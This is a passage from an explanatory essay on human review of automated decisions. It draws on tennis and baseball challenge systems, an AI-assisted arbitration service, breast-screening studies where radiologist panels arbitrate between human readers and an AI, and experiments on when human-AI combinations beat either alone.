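An organisation that adds an appeal system therefore has to consider how the people whose decisions it reviews will respond. If all remaining mistakes are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the researchers estimate that tennis could justify spending 32 percent more on review than it could if officials' calls stayed the same. But if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, a calculation that assumes calls stay the same overstates the value of review.

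Tennis also helps to separate an arbiter from some similar roles:

- A fact-finder establishes what happened, as Hawk-Eye does when it measures where a ball landed.
- An appeal body can replace somebody else's decision. Hawk-Eye did this after a challenge, and no further appeal was possible. Many appeal courts have another court above them.
- An auditor looks for mistakes and reports them, but doesn't change the decisions. Almog and colleagues found more than a thousand wrong calls that had stood, and no player got a point back.
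- An arbiter settles the matter. The chair umpire did so when she chose between awarding a point and replaying it, a question that no camera could answer.

A person or machine can have more than one of these roles. Hawk-Eye, for example, was fact-finder, appeal body and arbiter on where the ball landed.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement in 2026 for balls and strikes, which depend on whether a pitch passes through the strike zone. The umpire makes the call, and the batter, catcher or pitcher can appeal to the Automated Ball-Strike System. A team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* counts 10,557 challenges in the first season, 5,686 of them successful. Players mostly challenge calls that look wrong to them, so this success rate is not the umpires' error rate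 across all calls. In the first three weeks, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, players challenged only 2.6 percent of ball and strike calls.

Baseball's older video review, which covers questions such as whether a runner was safe, gives more weight to the original call. Officials watch a replay and let the call stand unless they see clear and convincing evidence against it. In 2026, 28.4 percent of the calls that teams challenged stood for lack of such evidence. The automated system gives the umpire's call no weight and can overturn one that missed by less than a tenth of an inch. A hospital or agency that sets up human review of an AI system must likewise choose whether, in doubtful cases, the system's output stands or the reviewer decides afresh.

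Baseball could also let the machine call every pitch. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) reports the league's claim that minor-league tests showed a "clear preference" for challenges among fans, players and managers. The writer doubts that the challenge system makes sense in the long run, since a machine that can easily correct the umpire's mistakes could prevent them instead. But he thinks it helps umpires in the meantime, because a team that has wasted its challenges has only itself to blame for a bad call.

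Players in both sports accepted a machine as the arbiter, which counts against the claim that only a person can end a dispute in a way the parties accept. However, the machine only had to measure where the ball went, and nothing the batter could say would improve that measurement. A builder who says that bad weather excused a delay, by contrast, wants somebody to consider the argument.

### The AI arbitrator

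The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes that two parties can argue on documents alone. Both must agree to use it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes roughly as follows:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the system summarises them.
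2. The system picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects to her, for example because of bias, the association removes her and the system picks another.
3. The parties check the summaries and comment on them.
4. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft and signs the award.
6. The parties have ten business days to ask her to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors. She can't otherwise change what she decided.

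The human arbitrator can also influence the draft before it is written. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), she reviews the summaries and the parties' comments before the system starts its legal analysis.

The arbitrator is the arbiter here because the award binds the parties only once she has signed it. The American Arbitration Association (2026) also offers a "Resolution Simulator", which applies the same reasoning to one party's documents, but its decision binds nobody. The arbitrator can rewrite the award, but that doesn't guarantee that she forms her own view of the case. An arbitrator who signs the draft unread has the same authority as one who tests every step of it. The parties never see the draft, so they can't easily tell how closely she checked it.

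The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* stresses that the award is the human arbitrator's and that people remain accountable. Yet under the association's rules, the parties agree that they can't hold the arbitrator liable for anything connected with the arbitration or call her to testify about it. Human arbitrators commonly have such protection, which lets them decide without fear of being sued by the loser, but it means that she answers for the award mainly by signing it.

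Her review matters more because courts check so little afterwards. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton explains that US courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator was biased, misbehaved or exceeded her powers, but generally can't examine her reasoning. He doubts that even an invented citation would be enough on its own to overturn an award. If she overlooks a bad argument in the draft, the loser will probably still be bound by the result.

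An arbitrator who lets a machine decide might be exceeding her powers, but US law hasn't settled this. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025. A month later, the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

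There is little evidence yet on how human arbitrators treat the drafts. The system had not produced its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. Like the bank's old loan decisions, those awards had to be final but not necessarily correct, so the system may have learned some of the arbitrators' mistakes.

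## A case with known outcomes: human panels arbitrating between radiologists and AI

In breast screening, later events often show whether an arbitration decision was correct. This is hard to check in a building dispute, because nothing that happens afterwards settles the question. If a screening panel decides that a woman needs no further tests and a doctor finds cancer a year later, researchers can compare the panel's decision with the diagnosis. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, made this comparison for thousands of cases in which panels of NHS staff arbitrated between a human reader and an AI system and made the final decision.

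### How the study worked

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers, mostly radiologists, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some cases go to arbitration, where a panel makes the final decision. One of the two London centres in the study sends a case to arbitration only when the readers disagree. The other does so whenever either reader wants a recall, so its panel can turn down a recall that both readers wanted.

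Warren and colleagues began with the scans of 50,000 women, most of them from 2016. They left out 4,354 women whose scans the AI was not designed to read, for example because of breast implants, and 44 with unclear records. For the remaining 45,602, they compared two arms. The human arm used both readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the AI system's output. Google developed the system, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

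The two arms together produced 8,732 cases that required arbitration under the centres' own rules. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers, working in pairs, decided these cases afresh. They had between 3 and 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. Each pair looked at the woman's scans, including any from her previous screening, and then at the two readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not how confident the system was.

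The panels were arbiters, and a later diagnosis served as the reference label. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the scan, which allows three years for the next screening and a little extra for late appointments. There were 723 such women, in three groups:

- 352 had screen-detected cancers, which doctors found after recalling them because of this scan.
- 136 had interval cancers, which surfaced between screenings after the women had been given the all-clear.
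- 235 had next-round cancers, which doctors found at the next screening.

### What the panels did to the results

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
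| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The "before" columns count a woman as flagged if either reader wanted to recall her. The 32.4 percent therefore includes some interval cancers that only the human reader flagged. The AI by itself flagged 27 percent.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the 723 cancers, 17 percent more than the human arm's 403. Afterwards the totals were 356 and 347, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The panels had dismissed nearly all of the extra cancers flagged by the AI. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI is "noninferior", meaning that they could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. But it didn't lead to earlier detection, although the figures before arbitration had suggested that it would.

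The panels also spared about 3,900 healthy women in the AI arm a recall, while failing to recall 117 women with cancer, or roughly 33 healthy women spared for each cancer missed. When the AI flagged a woman who stayed free of cancer, the panels overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer, so 96 percent of their rejections of the AI's recalls were right.

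That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer. A panel that rejected every recall would have been right 93 percent of the time.

Replacing the second reader with AI saved time but created more work for the panels. The number of ordinary readings fell by 46 percent, counting the scans that the AI couldn't process, which would still need two people. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that sends only disagreements to a panel, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, total reading time fell by 36 percent at the first centre and 44 percent at the second.

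### Was the AI right about the 93 women?

Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI's correct recalls of these 93 women. A recall counted as correct if the woman had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, wherever the AI had drawn its boxes. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the women and compared it with the boxes:

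- For 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had marked the cancer but also other areas.
- Four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one but not another.
- For 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

In those 36 cases, a panel that judged the tissue in the AI's box harmless may have been right. The woman had cancer or was about to develop it, but a recall could have helped her only if the follow-up tests had found something outside the box. The 48 cases in which the AI marked the cancer correctly are much better evidence that the panels dismissed the AI too readily.

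The companion study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covered 115,973 women at five screening services and shows how much the AI's detection rate depends on what counts as finding a cancer. The same AI flagged 25 percent of the women who later had interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88 percent of these flagged cases but the cancer itself in only 58 percent, so by the strictest definition it found about 15 percent of interval cancers.

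Even a well-placed box doesn't guarantee that doctors would have found the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists in a Swiss screening programme re-examined the earlier scans of women with interval cancers and saw nothing abnormal in 68.9 percent of them. Recalling a woman doesn't guarantee a diagnosis either. In 13.5 percent of the interval cancers, doctors had investigated the woman further after her screening and had not found the disease.

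The panels' reasons were often sensible. Three quarters of the 93 women had scans from a previous screening, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. A spot that has looked the same for three years is less likely to be cancer, and this AI did not use earlier scans. People are supposed to contribute this kind of outside information, but here it may have misled them. False alarms probably also made the panels trust the AI less. The scans of the 93 women had an average of 1.27 wrongly placed boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey complained that the system flagged too many calcifications, specks of calcium that are often harmless.

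### Selective labels

Warren and colleagues needed the long follow-up because women normally have a biopsy only after being recalled. If a panel rejects a recall, the woman has no biopsy, and her record shows no cancer unless one is found later. The arbiter's decision therefore helps determine the recorded outcomes that researchers later use to judge the arbiter. Banks have the same selective-labels problem with the applicants they turn down.

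A small example shows how badly this can distort a comparison:

1. Ten women in a group have a cancer that a biopsy would confirm.
2. Human readers recall seven of them. An AI would have recalled nine, made up of six of those seven and the other three.
3. Doctors biopsy only the women whom the readers recalled, so the records show seven cancers.
4. Against those records, the readers have a sensitivity of 100 percent and the AI 86 percent. The AI's three extra finds count as false alarms.
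5. If the three remaining cancers come to light during follow-up, the readers' sensitivity falls to 70 percent and the AI's rises to 90 percent.

This also explains why the human arm has a perfect score for screen-detected cancers before arbitration. A cancer could enter that group only if the original readers had flagged it. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI had a sensitivity of 91.3 percent when they counted only screen-detected cancers. With interval and next-round cancers included, its sensitivity fell to 54.1 percent, but the first human reader's was lower, at 43.7 percent.

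Selective labels are an even bigger problem when the AI reviews people's recalls. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an AI as a filter on 2,257 scans that had all led to a recall. The AI would have prevented 30 percent of the false alarms, but it would also have reduced sensitivity from 96.7 to 91.1 percent. The sample included only women whom readers had recalled, and the AI therefore had almost no chance to find a cancer that they had missed.

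Follow-up reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the AI flags a real cancer and the next screening also misses it, the flag still counts as a false alarm. Warren and colleagues also took out most of the women who had a normal scan but never came back, and replaced them with women who did come back. This made the labels more reliable, but women who stop attending may differ from those who return. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Doctors find these only because someone recalled the woman, so a reader gets credit for a recall that may not have helped her.

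### Recalling women on the AI's advice

Researchers can get some of the missing labels by recalling women whom only the AI has flagged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Aberdeen, called GEMINI, that did this. All 10,889 women had the usual double reading, and the human readers did not see the AI's output. When the AI recommended a recall but the human readers had decided against it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case using the AI's markings.

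This happened 1,345 times. The panel recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had found cancer in 106 other women. Human arbiters had already considered four of the 11 without the AI's help and decided not to recall them. The panel was instructed to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer, which may have mattered as well as the AI.

The panel spent no more than 30 seconds on 63 percent of the cases. When it dismissed a flag, the most common reason was that the area had not changed since the previous scan. One in five of the women it recalled had cancer, close to the 21.9 percent in the centre's routine screening, so it doesn't seem to have been careless in accepting the AI's suggestions. We don't yet know whether it rejected too many, because it sent 1,290 women away without further tests and the three-year follow-up that would reveal any interval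 cancers isn't available.

GEMINI used the AI as an extra check on two human readers, so the AI could find more cancers but couldn't save reading time. By itself, this check raised the recall rate by 11.3 percent and the workload by 6 percent. The headline workload saving of up to 31 percent comes from a simulation in which the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall.

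Panels in a Swedish trial seem to have trusted the AI's flags less than their colleagues'. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the panels recalled 14.2 percent of the women flagged by a radiologist and 4.6 percent of those flagged by the AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4 percent of those flagged by a radiologist and 22 percent of those flagged by the AI had cancer. The panels therefore found about five cancers per 1,000 radiologist flags and ten per 1,000 AI flags, even though they followed up only a third as many of the AI's flags per 1,000. They could probably have found more cancers by accepting more of the AI's flags, but how many more is uncertain because they may have already picked out the most obvious cases.

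### When the second reader knows that an AI read first

Part of the difference could come from how people react to the label "AI". *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Strasbourg with the scans of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or an AI read each scan first. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's markings and made the final decision, with no panel afterwards. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second readers whether the markings came from a person or an AI.

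Second readers corrected 19.1 percent of the first reader's mistakes when they knew who or what had made them, and 13.6 percent when they didn't. They were also more willing to correct the AI than a human. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. An earlier mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had found the reverse, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice.

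The extra scrutiny did not make the AI-first arrangement more accurate overall. Final decisions were right for 80.8 percent of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0 percent when a radiologist did. The difference arose mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers removed. The second readers corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about harmless large calcifications, but only 21 percent of those about harmless masses.

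Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had. The readers knew the source in seven of these cases and didn't in the other six, so the label "AI" can't be the whole explanation. All these rates would probably be different in ordinary screening, where about one woman in a hundred has cancer and readers can usually consult earlier scans, which Sossavi and colleagues did not provide.

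### What a retrospective reader study cannot show

The panels in Warren and colleagues' study knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. The first readers had made their decisions years earlier, expecting a human colleague to read the same scan, and might have been more or less careful if they had expected an AI. The study also could not show how panels would behave after a year with the system. If they learned how their cases turned out, they might get better at telling its correct flags from its false ones, or they might start to accept too many of them.

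A study of old scans also doesn't show how difficult it is to keep an AI's recall threshold properly set. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system in the background at working clinics, with a threshold based on scans from 2016, it flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service for recall, while the first human reader recalled 3.8 percent. They raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's rate fell to 6.7 percent. With the original threshold, a real panel would have faced far more disagreements than the reader study suggests. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, concludes that whether AI increases or reduces recalls seems to depend on the threshold and on how clinics settle disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

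Most importantly, no woman in a retrospective study is recalled because of the AI, so the study can't show whether earlier tests would have found her cancer or helped her. Showing that takes a trial in which the AI affects women's actual care. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women under AI-supported screening and 1.76 under ordinary double reading. The result is compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall in the rate to an 18 percent rise. The AI in that trial helped to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan, so the trial doesn't show how well panels handle an AI second reader.

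*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial closer to the arrangement Warren and colleagues studied. It involves 700,000 women at 30 sites and uses AI in place of the second human reader. If its panels reject as many of the AI's correct flags as the London panels did, the trial may find few additional cancers even if the AI is good at spotting them.

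## People as participants: when adding a human judgement improves the result

A participant's judgement is only one input to a decision, unlike a screening panel's ruling, and people usually ask for it to improve the decision. A formula can weigh her judgement against the system's, as when the bank averaged the loan officer's estimate with its own. Or she can weigh the two herself, as when a doctor reads an AI's advice before making a diagnosis. The doctor is then an arbiter as well as a participant.

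Complementarity means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This is a demanding test. Suppose a doctor is right 70 percent of the time on her own, and 80 percent with help from a system that is itself right 90 percent of the time. The system has helped the doctor, but her patients would do better with the system alone.

### When an override helps

Take a yes/no task, in which overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one. The system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer overturns a share *c* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct outputs. Errors make up 1 − *a* of all cases, so she gains (1 − *a*)*c* by correcting them. Correct outputs make up *a* of all cases, so she loses *af* through false overrides. Accuracy therefore changes by

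(1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

Suppose she overturns half of the errors and only 3 percent of the correct outputs. Per 1,000 cases, this gives:

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 27 | +2.3 points |
| 95% | 25 | 28.5 | −0.35 points |
| 99% | 5 | 29.7 | −2.5 points |

She is equally skilled in every row, but as the system improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. She breaks even when *c*/*f* equals *a*/(1 − *a*), at a system accuracy of about 94 percent. To improve on a system that is right 99 percent of the time, she would have to overturn its errors at more than 99 times the rate at which she overturns its correct outputs.

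Suppose the reviewer always insists on her own answer and is right with probability *h*, whether or not the system is right. Then *c* is *h*, *f* is 1 − *h*, and accuracy changes by *h* − *a*. This is why the insistent reviewer in the earlier example, who was right 90 percent of the time, added 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 to a system that was right 95 percent of the time. A reviewer can improve on a system more accurate than she is only if she is selective about when she overrules it.

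In practice, *c* and *f* will change along with the system. The errors that a better system still makes may be harder to spot, which lowers *c*. But a reviewer who learns that the system is nearly always right may overrule it less often, which lowers *f*.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors she corrects would have done an average harm of *v* and the errors she introduces do an average harm of *w*, her review is worth (1 − *a*)*cv* − *afw* per case, minus the cost of her time. Weighting the errors can change whether the review is worthwhile, in either direction. At 99 percent accuracy, she corrects 5 errors and introduces about 30, so the review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more than six times as bad. That is plausible if she catches missed tumours and her own mistakes only lead to unnecessary scans. At 90 percent, she corrects 50 errors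 and introduces 27, so the review does harm if her own errors are more than about twice as bad as the ones she corrects. This could happen if her corrections spare 50 healthy women a recall but her errors send 27 women with cancer home.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on complementarity. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

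To compare tasks that are scored in different ways, the analysis used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The experiments therefore found no complementarity on average.

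The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite one team's experiments in which adding people improved the result at one task and worsened it at another. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. At identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. To gain 17 points over the AI, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right only 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and people with the AI 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good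 at telling when to trust the AI.

The loss in this split is relative to the AI alone. Where the AI was the better of the two, people with AI still beat people alone by 0.74, slightly more than the overall average. A better model can raise the combined result while making the person's contribution harder to justify. So the split doesn't support the conclusion in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

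The meta-analysis has other limits. Results varied enormously between experiments, and most tasks asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. When people wrote or created something, the combination did better than either alone by 0.19, although this could be due to chance. Most experiments also gave people little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 told participants the right answers as they went along. Combinations did somewhat better in those studies, but no study varied the feedback to test whether it was the cause.

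### Trials with language models

Those experiments predate today's language models, but more recent trials in medicine had similar results. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a research review, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In another trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

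Later trials found larger gains over unaided doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a customised GPT system each made a diagnosis, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 75 percent of the time with their usual resources and 82 or 85 percent with the system, depending on who went first. The system alone scored 90 percent. The difference between 85 and 90 percent could be chance, but there is no sign that the clinicians improved on the system's accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians improved from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with help from a language model. Complementarity would also require them to do better than the model alone.

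Ordinary users show the same pattern. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. AI help raised their accuracy by 21 points. But GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people using it, and people using the weaker Llama model were about as accurate as that model alone.

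All the models named here are at least two years old, and newer ones are much more capable. By the override formula, greater capability makes it harder for a person to add accuracy, unless she also gets better at telling the system's errors from its correct answers. Few trials have measured this for current models.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An experiment with radiologists helps to explain why people assisted by AI so often do worse than they could. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays either alone or with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray. The reference label was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

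The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. The AI's help made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a patient didn't have the disease, and less accurate when it was unsure.

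Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about a quarter of what would have been right if it had been independent of their own. They also treated the two as independent, even though both drew on the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight can waste good advice, but it can't make a radiologist worse off than she was without it. She moves in the right direction and stops too soon. Counting evidence twice can do real damage, as in this example:

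1. Before seeing any evidence, a radiologist thinks a patient is as likely to have the disease as not.
2. His clinical history makes the disease ten times less likely, so the odds are 1 to 10.
3. A shadow on his X-ray makes it four times more likely, so the odds are 4 to 10, a probability of 29 percent.
4. The AI, which has noticed the same shadow and nothing else, also reports odds of 4 to 1 in favour of disease.
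5. The AI has told her nothing new, so she should stay at 29 percent. If she treats its report as independent, she multiplies by four again and gets odds of 16 to 10, or 62 percent.

The AI has changed the radiologist's diagnosis without giving her any new information. An uncertain AI can mislead her more subtly. Suppose a disease affects 10 percent of patients, and she sees a shadow that makes her fairly sure that this patient has it. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is only 30 percent. She should become less confident, because the AI treats the shadow as weaker evidence than she did. But if she forgets that the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account, she may compare 30 percent with the usual 10 percent and become more confident. The radiologists made a similar mistake. When the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60 percent, their own estimates went up on average,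 though correct reasoning would have lowered them.

The reference label in this study came from specialists' opinions, so it could favour the radiologists if they tended to make the same errors. However, the main results held with labels constructed in several other ways, and the AI beat most of the radiologists anyway.

### What makes a judgement worth adding

A person who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results if she has evidence that it lacks. Kong and colleagues model this mathematically by treating evidence as separate clues, some of which the person and the AI share. With ideal weighting, the combination is more accurate than either alone unless the AI already has all of the person's clues.

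For example, suppose a person is right 80 percent of the time and an AI 90 percent. By the model's formulas, if they have no clues in common and their judgements are weighted ideally, the combination would be right about 94 percent of the time. This falls to 91 percent if the AI already has half of the person's clues, and to 90 percent if it has all of them. If they have no clues in common but the person gives the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves, the combination is right 89 percent of the time, slightly less than the AI alone.

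A person and an AI that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. A blurred X-ray may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, in which case she won't correct the AI's error. Calling the patient's doctor could reveal something the X-ray doesn't show. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the radiology study, suggests training AI to concentrate on information that people aren't already using, rather than to be as accurate as possible by itself.

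A person also has to know when to defer to the system, which depends partly on how well she knows her own ability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI helped less able participants more, but among equally able people the benefit depended on how accurately they judged their own ability. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information rather than because they distrusted the AI.

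People can become more willing to defer without deferring at the right times. In the trial with 46 physicians, the language model sometimes gave a citation that supported its advice. When it did, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent, but physicians resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. Citations therefore lowered both *f* and *c* in the override formula. The lower *f* is welcome, but the lower *c* means that more of the model's errors get through, which is a form of automation bias.

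### Judging in parallel, taking advice or dividing the cases

One way to combine a person's judgement with a system's is parallel judgement, in which both judge the case separately and a fixed rule combines the results. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically is well known to produce complementarity, meaning a result better than either achieves alone. A rule can give each judgement the right weight and allow for their overlap, which people find hard to do in their heads. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well such a rule would work in the radiology experiment. Given one random patient with a disease and one without it, the AI alone gives the higher probability to the patient with the disease 85 percent of the time, and the combined estimate would do so 88 percent of the time.

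The drawback is that a person must judge every case, including the easy ones. A rule also reduces her judgement to a number. If she learns that the X-ray belongs to a different patient, averaging her estimate with the AI's makes no sense.

In sequential advice, either the person or the AI judges first and the other responds. This is the usual arrangement in the experiments above, and it lets the person apply a reason that no rule anticipated. But it also leaves her to weigh the AI's judgement against her own. It is unclear whether she should see the AI's answer before forming her own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI answered first and 82 percent when it answered second, a difference that could be due to chance.

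Dividing the cases between an AI and a person avoids having to weigh their judgements against each other. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and right about 98 percent of those, but right about only 70 percent of the other 200. A person is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds. The AI alone would get 924 cases right, and the person alone 850. If the AI decides the cases it is confident about and the person decides the rest, they get 954 right. The person is less accurate than the AI overall, but she improves the result because she decides only the cases on which she is better.

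Agarwal and colleagues estimated the best way to divide their chest X-rays between the AI and radiologists, assuming that each radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists could correctly combine the AI's estimate with their own evidence, it would be best to show it to them much more often. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction, but showing them the prediction added almost nothing.

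Division works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the example above, the AI makes 16 mistakes on cases it is confident about, and no person sees them. If the AI becomes overconfident, perhaps because it is used on a new kind of patient, that number could grow without anyone noticing. Researchers have also tested division much less than advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance.

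### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Advocates of human oversight often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the cause was probably sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

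Petrov was a participant. He couldn't launch a counterattack himself, and his report was one input to a decision his superiors would have made. But they would have had only minutes to decide, so they might have given his report a lot of weight.

He had evidence beyond the satellite data. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar didn't confirm the launches. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he had doubts about its reliability. He later said he was far from certain.

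He only had to judge the early-warning system when it raised an alarm, so *a* in the override formula is its accuracy on those nights, which is far lower than its accuracy over the whole year. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. It is right on 99.9 percent of nights, yet about 99 percent of its alarms are false. So *a* is about 1 percent, and even a fairly crude reviewer will correct far more errors than she introduces. Confirming a false alarm was also the worse mistake, because it could have started a nuclear war, while dismissing a real attack would have left the Soviet leadership less time to respond.

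None of this shows how good Petrov's judgement was. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the evidence would have made the same report. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how Petrov would have responded to a real attack, and there has never been one.

People also remember successful overrides more readily than mistaken ones. Overruling a machine and preventing a disaster makes a good story, but when a doctor dismisses a correct warning and the patient gets worse, often nobody connects the two. Some mistaken overrides have been catastrophic. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew received an instruction to climb from their automatic collision-avoidance system, but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed. The planes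 collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

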